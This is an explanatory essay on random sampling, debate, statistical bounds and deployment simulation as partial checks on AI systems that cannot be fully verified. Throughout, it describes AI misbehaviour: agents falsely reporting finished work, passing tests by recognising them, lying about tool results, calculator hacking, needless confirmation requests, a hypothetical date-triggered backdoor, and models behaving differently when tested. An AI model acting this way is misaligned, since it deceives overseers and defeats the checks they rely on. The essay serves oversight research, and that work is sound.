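# Sampling, debate and other partial checks on AI systems whose behaviour cannot be fully verified

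## Why AI behaviour cannot be checked in full

Partial checking means judging an AI system's behaviour as a whole by examining only some of it. The developer's own staff, a customer or an outside auditor may do the checking. They look at a random sample of outputs, the cases most likely to go wrong, whatever a cheaper AI model flags, or a single point that an opposing AI picks out. Auditors check company accounts in much the same way, and so do factories when they inspect finished parts.

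*Verification* means establishing that a system meets its *specification* on every input it could receive. A specification is a precise statement of acceptable behaviour. A *review* is a careful, expensive examination of one output or action, by people or by a strong AI system. The *failure rate* is the probability that an output is bad when the input comes from a stated distribution, such as last month's customer requests. This rate depends on the distribution, so the same model might fail on one in a million ordinary requests and one in three requests from somebody trying to make it fail.

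A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and reports back on software work with little supervision. Suppose one takes 1,000,000 actions and its overseers can review only 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent. A bad action might be deleting a test that kept failing, copying a password into a log file, or telling the user that a job is done when it isn't. The last is a familiar complaint. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

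Overseers would rather verify all of an AI system's behaviour than check 1 per cent of it. Three obstacles prevent this: the number of possible inputs, the difficulty of proving things about neural networks, and the lack of a specification for most of what people want.

### The number of inputs

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, which is a fairly typical size, allows 10^500 different sequences of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. The coding agent reads far more than that before each action, including its instructions, the files in the project, error messages and its own earlier output. Nobody can run the model on more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

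The agent's million actions are themselves only a sample of what it could do. If the overseers paid to review all of them and found no problems, they would know that the agent behaved well on a million inputs, but they would not have verified it, because the next project might contain a file unlike anything in the first million. This is why Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, distinguish formal verification, which can guarantee the absence of errors, from testing and adversarial attack (deliberately searching for inputs that break the system), which cannot.

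A proof can cover more inputs than anyone could test. Mathematicians prove statements about infinitely many integers without trying each one, and engineers prove properties of some computer programs in the same way. A large input space therefore prevents exhaustive testing, but whether it also prevents verification depends on how hard the proofs are to find.

### The hardness of proof

The oldest precise answer concerns ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network adds up its weighted inputs to get a sum *x*, then outputs max(0, *x*), which is *x* if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers about the simplest kind of requirement, a list of linear inequalities on the network's inputs and another on its outputs. The problem is to determine whether any input satisfies the first list while its output satisfies the second. In a safety check, the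 second list describes a bad outcome, and the network passes if no such input exists.

Katz and colleagues proved that this question is NP-complete. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, and that a fast method for finding solutions would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method. Here a proposed solution is a bad input, which can be checked by running the network on it. As far as anyone knows, there is no comparably short proof that no bad input exists, which is what an overseer wants to establish.

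The proof builds logical formulas out of ReLUs. Take three inputs that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true). The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃)) acts as an "or", because it equals 1 if at least one input is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up the outputs of *n* of these clauses, and requiring the total to be *n* forces every clause to be true. Deciding whether some setting of the inputs achieves this is 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. Anyone who could always verify small ReLU networks quickly could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

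Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired gaps in this argument, so the theorem stands. One gap was that Katz and colleagues had not shown that a bad input can always be written down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, where every weight and bias takes one of just three values: one negative, zero and one positive. The problem becomes easy if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. For any given pattern of which units are on and which are off, the rest is linear programming, which computers do fast. But *n* units have 2^*n* on-off patterns, which is about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

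Yet Katz and colleagues went on to verify 45 networks of exactly 300 units each, taken from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for instance, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Another property was false, and their solver produced an input that violated it. The solver never needed to explore most of the on-off choices. Running times varied enormously, even within one network. Around one test point, it took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the inputs would alter the advice, and about four hours to prove the same for changes of up to 0.1. NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks and all requirements, and a particular network may be much easier to verify.

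Language models are transformers, in which each position in a text collects information from other positions through a mechanism called attention. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) says that researchers have taken up the verification of transformers only "sparingly". *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies unique-hard-attention transformers, in which each position attends to exactly one other position, the highest-scoring one. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all, of any length, is EXPSPACE-complete. If "accept" stands for "do the forbidden thing", the problem is to decide whether any input can make the transformer misbehave. EXPSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of those that a computer can solve using memory exponential in the size of the problem. Deciding whether two transformers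 accept the same inputs, which an overseer might want to know after a model update, is also EXPSPACE-complete.

Testing can miss some AI behaviour because even a small transformer can check the steps of an extremely long count. Bergsträßer and colleagues built a family of transformers whose size grows only polynomially in a number *n*, while the shortest input each accepts has at least 2^(2^*n*) symbols. At *n* = 10, that length has 309 digits. No test could find an accepted input, because it would be too long to write down.

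The EXPSPACE result applies less to the coding agent than the name suggests. An input with that many symbols could never reach a deployed model, which reads a limited amount of text at a time. If inputs are capped at a length short enough to run, the question for these transformers is in NP, because a proposed bad input can be checked by running the model on it. Deployed models also use softmax attention, which blends information from many positions, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the analysis of softmax transformers to future work. They also point out that their proof needs transformers that encode huge counters, which no one has shown that ordinary training produces. Some restricted designs that break ties in attention differently fall into a smaller class, NEXP.

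The coding agent is harder to check in another respect. Unique-hard-attention transformers that answer in one pass cannot tell whether a string of identical letters has even length. An agent that writes out intermediate steps before acting can compute more. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that softmax transformers with such a "chain of thought", given a suitable way of encoding positions, can carry out any computation that any computer can. No algorithm can settle every interesting question about the behaviour of machines that powerful. This result is also an idealisation, because it puts no limit on the length of the chain of thought.

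Großmann surveys these theorems in *AI Alignment is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) and rightly notes that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify. They rule out a general procedure that works quickly on every system. The scale of today's language models and the limits of current methods also prevent verification. Tools for verifying feed-forward networks have improved for a decade, but Bergsträßer and colleagues judge that transformers remain "largely out of reach".

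### The missing specification

Even a perfect verifier would need a requirement to verify. For the aircraft networks, the requirement was a handful of inequalities about distances, speeds and scores. A few requirements for the coding agent are equally precise, such as "the program passes these 200 tests" or "the agent never writes outside this directory". But an agent can pass 200 tests by writing code that recognises them, and nobody has a formula for "the status report gives a fair picture of what was done".

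Großmann divides the difficulty into three parts. First, people disagree about what the system should do, and no rule for combining their views satisfies all reasonable parties. Second, even where people agree, their behaviour and instructions are incomplete evidence of what they want, and whether an action is acceptable can depend on facts that nobody knows yet. For example, help with a protein interaction looks harmless until a pathogen is found that relies on a similar one. Third, wants change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves. One reply, which Großmann credits to Gabriel and Keeling, is to aim for principles that come out of a fair process instead of one true set of values. Großmann answers that somebody must then specify the fair process. The dispute matters more for broad human values than for a coding agent, whose users can mostly recognise bad work but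 have no way to write down their judgement for all cases in advance.

Could the parties talk until they agreed? Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, puts a lower limit on how much talking that takes. The model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* tasks, which stand for objectives such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy. Each task has a finite set of possible situations and a function that scores each situation between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs, exchange messages and update. They succeed when, on every task, every two agents' expected scores lie within ε of each other, with probability above 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any protocol must exchange on the order of

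*M* · *N*² · log(1/ε)

bits. Twice as many objectives cost twice as much, and twice as many agents cost four times as much.

The assumptions deliberately favour the agents. They are perfectly rational Bayesian reasoners with unlimited computing power, and their messages arrive without noise, but they do not share a starting belief (a common prior). Real people and models would presumably do worse. However, the theorem shows only that *some* scoring functions and starting beliefs require this much communication, and the amount is small unless *M* is large. Five objectives, ten agents and an ε of 0.01 give a few thousand bits, up to a constant factor, which is less than a page of text. The bound becomes a practical problem when nearly every situation needs its own objective, because the number of situations can itself be exponential.

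Nayebi shows that the communication needed in the worst case also grows in proportion to the number of situations, *D*, if each message can shift beliefs only by a limited factor per bit and the agents first build a common prior in a standard way. Agents with limited computing power, which learn about one another's beliefs by sampling, need on the order of 1/ν samples to find a disagreement confined to a rare event of probability around ν. Nayebi concludes that overseers should concentrate on the safety-critical parts of the space rather than try to cover it uniformly.

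Nayebi's model also makes a more hopeful assumption, that computationally limited agents have no explicit description of the scoring function and need only be able to evaluate it on a given situation. Review depends on the same ability. A senior engineer who could not define an honest status report can often tell whether one is honest by reading it next to the command log.

### Two ways to miss a bad action

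Relying on review allows two kinds of error. A *sampling miss* is a bad output that nobody reviewed, and a *review miss* is one that a reviewer failed to recognise as bad. Suppose 100 of the coding agent's million actions are bad, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the overseers review 10,000 actions chosen at random. On average, they review one bad action, and the other 99 are sampling misses. If the one they review is a false claim that all tests passed, and the reviewer doesn't rerun the tests, it becomes a review miss and the overseers find no bad actions.

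A larger budget, or a better choice of what to review, reduces the number of problems that sampling misses. Neither helps a reviewer who cannot tell good work from bad. Using software to judge the work may not solve this either, since *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that recognising a harmful output may be infeasible for any efficient filter.

### Four kinds of assurance

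Methods of checking also differ in what they entitle an overseer to conclude.

A **proof for all inputs** is full verification. The theorem about distant aircraft covers every sensor reading in the stated range, including those no aircraft will ever record. Such a proof can still mislead if the specification is wrong or the solver has a flaw. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic, which can introduce rounding errors, and left stronger guarantees of soundness to future work. Nobody can offer such a proof for the coding agent as a whole. Overseers can sometimes prove a narrow property, such as "never writes outside this directory", by verifying the ordinary software that grants the agent its permissions rather than the network itself.

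A **statistical bound over a distribution** has the form "with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than N in a million actions of this kind are bad". Reviewers can establish one without understanding how the network works internally, but the cases they review must be a random sample from the distribution and their verdicts must be correct. The bound no longer applies when the agent moves to a different kind of work.

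Other theorems give guarantees that hold only if other parties play in a certain way. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides between them. Theorists can prove that the honest side wins if the debaters play as well as the theorem requires and, as Nayebi stresses, if the human judge is correct and unbiased. If two trained models play some other way, an overseer may learn little about them from the theorem, even if its mathematics is flawless.

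The last kind of partial check is the **unproved rule of thumb**. Overseers might spend all 10,000 reviews on the actions that a cheaper model rates most suspicious, assuming that these are bad more often than others. The assumption is reasonable, and this method may catch many more bad actions than a random sample would. But no theorem limits how many bad actions remain among the 990,000 unreviewed ones, and the evidence for the rule is how well it worked on earlier agents.

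## What a random sample of outputs can show

The simplest way for the overseers to use their 10,000 reviews is to pick actions at random. Logging software, which the agent cannot edit, records and numbers all 1,000,000 actions. After the agent has finished, the overseers draw 10,000 of the numbers at random and review those actions. Every action has the same 1 per cent chance of selection, so any difference between the reviewed actions and the other 990,000 is due to luck, and the overseers can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

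### Why the agent must not be able to predict the choice

If the agent completes an action before anyone decides whether to review it, and cannot predict that decision, then it cannot behave better on the reviewed actions than on the rest, and both groups come from the same distribution. Overseers can easily lose this guarantee, for example by reviewing every hundredth action, reviewing only actions from office hours, or generating the random numbers in advance and leaving them in a file that the agent can read. A pattern in which actions get reviewed can make the results misleading even if the agent never exploits it. If the agent's work gets worse late in long sessions, reviewers who always start with the first action of a session will overestimate its quality.

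Random review of deployed work also avoids a weakness of testing before release. A model's test results carry over to real use if the inputs in both come from the same distribution, but the two distributions always differ at least slightly, if only in the date. In an extreme case, a model might behave well until somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored, and behave badly from then on. Its developers could not test it under those conditions because they would need the factors. Reviewers who keep drawing random actions from the deployed model's log would start to see bad ones soon after the change, provided the bad ones were frequent enough.

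Random review uses the same mathematics as a validation set, the random part of their data that machine-learning engineers routinely hold back to test a model. But random review takes its cases from the deployed work itself. The training data can therefore differ from the current work in any way, and although the mismatch may make the model worse at its job, the reviewers will still measure correctly how much worse.

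Reviewing a random sample of an agent's outputs can show how often it misbehaves across its actual work, which is an average-case guarantee, but cannot show that no input would lead to disaster. For example, an agent might behave well until somebody factors RSA-2048, and a clean sample from the day before would give no warning. If a single bad action can cause a disaster, the overseers may find it too late. One proposed remedy is to make the model justify its answers, perhaps in a debate, and to reject any answer whose justification depends on something irrelevant, such as the date. This assumes that only true justifications convince reviewers and that the model really acts for the reasons it gives.

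Reviewers must also judge every action they sample. Suppose they set aside 500 of the 10,000 actions as too hard to judge. Their conclusions then don't cover actions of that kind, and the full log probably contains about 50,000 of them.

### The chance of missing every failure

Let *p* be the failure rate. A randomly chosen action is acceptable with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* random actions are all acceptable is

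(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the overseers review *n* actions and find nothing wrong. By convention, they rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. To find where that limit lies, they solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

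*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If reviewers check n randomly chosen actions and find no bad ones, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of bad actions is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 10,000 actions checked, the limit is about 3 in 10,000, so a million actions could still include about 300 bad ones.

The figure of 300 is an upper bound, and the true number may well be zero. The 95 per cent means that if the log contained 300 bad actions, about 95 of every 100 random samples of this size would include at least one. It is not the probability that the log contains fewer than 300 bad actions. To calculate that, the overseers would also need to say how likely they thought various failure rates were before they sampled. For 99 per cent confidence, they must replace the 3 with 4.6, which raises the bound to about 460.

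Another calculation gives the same numbers. A 1 per cent sample has a 99 per cent chance of missing any given bad action, so the chance that it misses all *B* bad actions is about 0.99^*B*.

| Bad actions in the million | Average number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 300 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.00004 |

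Random review is very good at exposing frequent failures but poor at finding rare ones. If the agent falsely reports success once in every thousand actions, the overseers are almost certain to notice. If it copies a password into a public log file ten times in the million actions, they will most likely see none of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, they would have to review about 259,000 actions, roughly 26 times their budget. They would have to review 950,000 to have the same chance of catching a single bad action.

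The bound on the failure rate depends on the number of reviews and hardly at all on the size of the log. If a company expanded its use of the agent from one million actions to 100 million and kept the same review team, 10,000 clean reviews would still limit the failure rate to about 3 in 10,000. But that rate would allow 30,000 bad actions instead of 300.

If the reviewers find one bad action among the 10,000, the upper limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or 470 in the million. The bad action is probably more useful to them than the new limit, because they can search the rest of the log for others like it.

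These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad action they see. If they recognise only half, the 300 becomes 600. The figures also change if the overseers sample whole sessions instead of single actions, since bad actions may cluster in a few sessions.

### Measuring a failure rate

Catching one failure is much cheaper than measuring how often failures happen. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, work through the case of a model that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, so that *p* = 0.00001. An evaluator who estimates *p* as the share of failures in *n* random cases will typically be wrong by about

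√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

which is the standard error of the estimate. Suppose the evaluator wants a standard error ε of 0.000001, a tenth of the rate itself. Since 1 − *p* is almost 1, the required number of cases is about *p*/ε², or 0.00001 divided by 0.000000000001. That comes to ten million.

If a system fails about once in 100,000 cases, a random sample of about 300,000 cases gives a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Measuring the failure rate takes a larger sample because the precision depends on the number of failures found. Ten million cases would contain about 100 failures, and that count would usually vary by about 10, or 10 per cent, from one sample to another. An evaluator who finds only one failure learns little more than that the rate isn't zero.

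Ten million is also ten times as many actions as the coding agent takes. Even if the overseers reviewed the entire log and counted every bad action, they wouldn't know the agent's underlying failure rate to within 10 per cent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.00001 could easily take 7 bad actions in one million and 13 in the next million.

The same problem arises when choosing the more reliable of two models. Kim and colleagues tested two small language models on variants of one school maths problem, taking the majority of 16 answers each time. Using a method that concentrates on inputs where failures are likely, they estimated failure rates of 0.0254 per cent for gpt-oss-20b-low and 0.0614 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On an ordinary test of a few hundred questions, both would usually get full marks. Even in 10,000 random cases, the better model would fail only 2.5 times on average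 and the worse one 6.1 times. In about one such comparison in seven, the worse model would fail no more often than the better one.

### Checking part of one document

Sampling works the same way within a single output. When the coding agent finishes a large job, it might write a report with 40 factual claims about which tests it ran, which files it changed and what still needs fixing. Suppose 2 of the claims are false and a reviewer has time to check 5, chosen at random. The probability that both false claims are among the 35 unchecked ones is 35/40 × 34/39, or about 0.76, so the report would pass the check about three times in four.

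These numbers come from Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, who ask how much more a reader should trust a document once it has passed. Their model has two kinds of document. Reliable documents contain no false claims and always pass. Unreliable ones contain a fixed number of false claims and pass with some probability *q*, which is 0.76 in the example. If *r* is the probability that the reader gave to "reliable" before the check, then Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass:

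*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*) · *q*).

Bańka and Chudziak call this the Predictive Value of Pass. In the 40-claim example, passing all five checks raises a reader's confidence only from 50 per cent to about 57 per cent.

Whether 57 per cent is good enough depends on the stakes. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, a reader should accept a report if the expected gain from relying on a reliable one at least equals the expected loss from relying on an unreliable one. At 57 per cent, that holds only if the loss from a bad report is less than about 1.3 times the gain from a good one. Five checks out of 40 are far too few if the report will decide whether new code goes into a payment system.

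If the number of checks and false claims stays the same, a longer unreliable document is more likely to pass. Bańka and Chudziak simulated audits with 5 checks and 2 false claims, and lengthened the documents from 10 claims to 80 by adding only true ones. The share of unreliable documents that passed rose from 22 to 88 per cent, while the Predictive Value of Pass, the share of passing documents that are reliable, fell from 0.82 to 0.53. With equal numbers of reliable and unreliable documents, the overall pass rate rose from 61 to 94 per cent. A manager who watched only the pass rate would think that quality had improved, although each unreliable document still contained two false claims.

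The documents were built from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims labelled by whether the evidence supports them, and the labels served as the reviewer's verdicts. With random selection and perfect verdicts, the results had to match the formula apart from sampling noise, so they confirm the arithmetic but show little about how people check real reports.

Bańka and Chudziak also use the formula to calculate how many claims a reader needs to check. With 2 false claims and a starting point of 50 per cent, a reader who wants a Predictive Value of Pass of at least 80 per cent must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. For 90 per cent, the numbers are 7 and 53. The number of checks needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the document. The problem is much milder when the number of false claims also grows with length. If one claim in five is false at every length, the Predictive Value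 of Pass for the same number of checks drops only from 0.82 to 0.76 between 10 claims and 80. Partial checks therefore add least trust to long documents that are almost entirely correct, which are what a good AI system usually produces. Bańka and Chudziak recommend that organisations either increase the number of checks with the number of claims or limit document length.

The advice is sound, but the formula needs two inputs that a reader rarely has: a starting probability and the number of false claims in an unreliable document. It also treats all claims as equally important. A false claim that every test passed matters far more than a wrong line number, so a sensible reviewer would check the claim about tests first instead of choosing at random. The formula for *q* would then no longer apply.

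The same reasoning can be used to work out how much the 10,000 clean reviews should change the overseers' confidence. Suppose they initially think it equally likely that the agent took no bad actions or exactly 300. After a clean sample, they should be about 95 per cent confident that it took none. If the alternative is 10 bad actions instead of 300, a clean sample should raise their confidence from 50 per cent to only 52.5 per cent.

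### Driverless miles

Driverless cars pose a similar testing problem, because fatal crashes are rare and test driving is expensive. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial, so the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance of a death in any one mile. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

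Estimating the fatality rate takes far more driving than putting an upper bound on it. Kalra and Paddock found that the cars would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, enough for 96 deaths at the human rate, to estimate it to within 20 per cent. The same fleet would need 400 years to drive that far. More common failures need much less driving. Reported injuries happen about 70 times as often as deaths, and 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to bound their rate at the human level. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before putting the cars on sale. At the time, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

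Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly RAND's 275 million, but the miles came from a working taxi service, so they could not inform the decision to launch it. RAND's figure also applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. The company says it has not yet driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. It has driven far enough to test more common outcomes, and reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, with roughly 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

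Other evidence can reduce the number of test miles required. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road tests with what engineers already have reason to believe about a car's safety, which in one example lowers the requirement from 275 million fatality-free miles to 69 million. How far the lower figure can be trusted depends on the quality of the earlier evidence.

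People reviewed a random sample of the coding agent's actions, and the random selection alone justifies conclusions about the actions they didn't review. Waymo's past miles, by contrast, are not a random sample from a pool that includes next year's, so anyone who uses them to predict next year's safety must assume that roads, weather and software will stay much the same. Even the assumption that each trial is independent of the last is at best an approximation, because successive decisions by a car's software may affect one another (Salako and Muhammad, 2026, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*).

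Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software releases. The company mostly analyses them together because dividing the miles would leave too few for each comparison, and it uses a separate process to judge whether each new release is safe. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the stricter view that testing supports a claim about reliability only if the same version of the software did the driving. Combined mileage is a fair measure of how safe the service has been on average, but the newest release may contain a fault that no earlier release had. Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work on carrying evidence across a software change, some of which has to assume that the change was an improvement, even though that is often in doubt.

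The coding agent's developer may change it even more often. Suppose the developer updates it after every 100,000 actions, so that the million actions are split among ten versions and each version gets about 1,000 of the random reviews. If all 10,000 reviews are clean, the overseers can still conclude that at most about 300 of the million actions were bad. But all 300 could belong to the newest version, whose own 1,000 clean reviews limit its failure rate only to 3 in 1,000. The overseers could start counting again at each update, or argue that an update was too small to matter. With ordinary software, an engineer can sometimes support that argument by showing which parts of the program the change affects. This is much harder with a neural network, because further training can change behaviour on tasks that the developer never meant to affect.

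## Making the test sample resemble real use

A new version of the coding agent has no log to sample until somebody uses it, so overseers who want to know its failure rate before release have to run it on test cases. If they find no failures in a sample of tests, they can put an upper limit on the failure rate only for tests of that kind.

A mismatch between the tests and the real work can do more damage than bad luck in sampling. Suppose the new version works well except when a tool breaks down halfway through a job. Such breakdowns affect 5 per cent of its real actions and none of the test cases. If 1 in 100 of the affected actions is bad, a million real actions will include about 500 bad ones. Ten thousand clean tests would seem to rule out more than 300 bad actions in that million, and a million clean tests would seem to rule out more than 3, so more testing of the same kind would only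 make the overseers more confident in a wrong estimate.

Test prompts often differ from the prompts a model gets in real use. Developers write many test prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or choose them because they made an earlier model misbehave. Such prompts show how a model handles hard cases, but its failure rate on them has no fixed relation to its failure rate in ordinary use. The tools may differ too, since a test usually gives the agent a small mock project instead of a live one. The model may also recognise the test and behave differently.

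### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to reduce all these differences by giving an unreleased model real conversations to continue. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out the method in five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives a *prefix*, and removes everything after it.
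2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and then freezes the grader, an AI model with written instructions for labelling replies. The share of replies that the grader labels as a given kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast for that kind.
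5. After release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

Freezing the grader prevents a change in labelling from being mistaken for a change in the model. But if the grader misses some kind of lie before release, it will also miss it afterwards, and the two rates will still agree. A good match shows that the developer can predict the grader's labels, but those labels still need checking against the correct verdicts (ground truth).

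Each replay covers a single reply, so it doesn't show how users would have responded to the new model or where the conversation would have gone. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's current methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

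The coding agent's overseers could do much the same. They would pick 10,000 random points in the old version's log, restore the project to its state at each point, let the new version take the next action, and review that action.

### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, some related to content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and others to honesty, such as inventing a tool's results. The sample excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the measured rates cover only the remaining traffic.

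The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but they had improved the method after the model's release, so the forecasts were not made entirely in advance.

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a collection of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine of the content categories. In 13 cases, the real rate in one of these categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. Deployment simulation got the direction of the change right in 12 of the 13 cases (92 per cent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 per cent).

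Thirteen cases is a small sample, and three of the six errors with Challenging Prompts have the same cause. All three concern extremism, where the models failed none of the prompts, so the test showed no change. The real rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. If small changes are included, the scores are closer, with simulation right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

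Simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where an error by a factor of two counts the same for rare and common misbehaviour. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates correlate at about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with the old GPT-5.2 rates.

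Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat the simple assumption that nothing changes between releases. Overall, it didn't. They scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed number of bad replies. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. A few categories, with rates per 100,000 replies, show why:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
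|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to have finished work when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer who assumed that rates would not change would have been almost exactly right about false claims of finished work, but would have had no warning that lies about tools were about to triple. Simulation predicted the new rate more closely than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 steadier categories. Nobody knows before release which categories will stay steady, so simulation is mainly useful as a warning of change.

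The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They had also predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled. They concede that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

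### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the conversations have changed or because the replay does not reproduce the live system. To separate these causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations after release. Write *r*(5.4) for the real rate of some misbehaviour and *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 continues conversations from GPT-5.2. Then

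*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The left side is the full error of the forecast. The first bracket is the difference from changing only the source of the conversations, with the same model and replay system. The second is the difference between the replay system and the live one, with conversations from the same release. The two errors can cancel. If old conversations double the rate and the replay system halves it, the forecast will be right by accident.

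The replay system accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect replay system, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since corrected. This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can fix a replay system but cannot get next month's conversations in advance.

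Changes in the conversations still matter. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more during one model's lifetime than between successive models, which suggests replaying only the most recent traffic. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, so changes in user behaviour may not explain all of the variation. The four releases were also similar products. If the next coding agent can run a company's servers, people will give it jobs for which the old log contains no prefix.

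Outside auditors face a bigger mismatch because they cannot see a company's private logs. Williams and colleagues tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, instead. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent private conversations. An auditor using WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category would have been right 63.9 per cent of the time, somewhat better than chance.

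### Replaying an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to replay than chatbots. An agent may run a test, query a database or send a network request, and the result depends on the state of systems outside the conversation. It is often impossible to restore all of those systems to their earlier state. Connecting an unreleased agent to the live systems would risk causing the damage that the replay is meant to predict.

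Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. If a command needed no outside resources, the model could run it on the copied code and return the real output.

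To measure realism, a GPT-5.4-based judge compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and judged which was real. Without the extra resources, it mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time. With all of them, the rate was 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would produce. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own sessions also gave misbehaviour rates close to those in real internal use.

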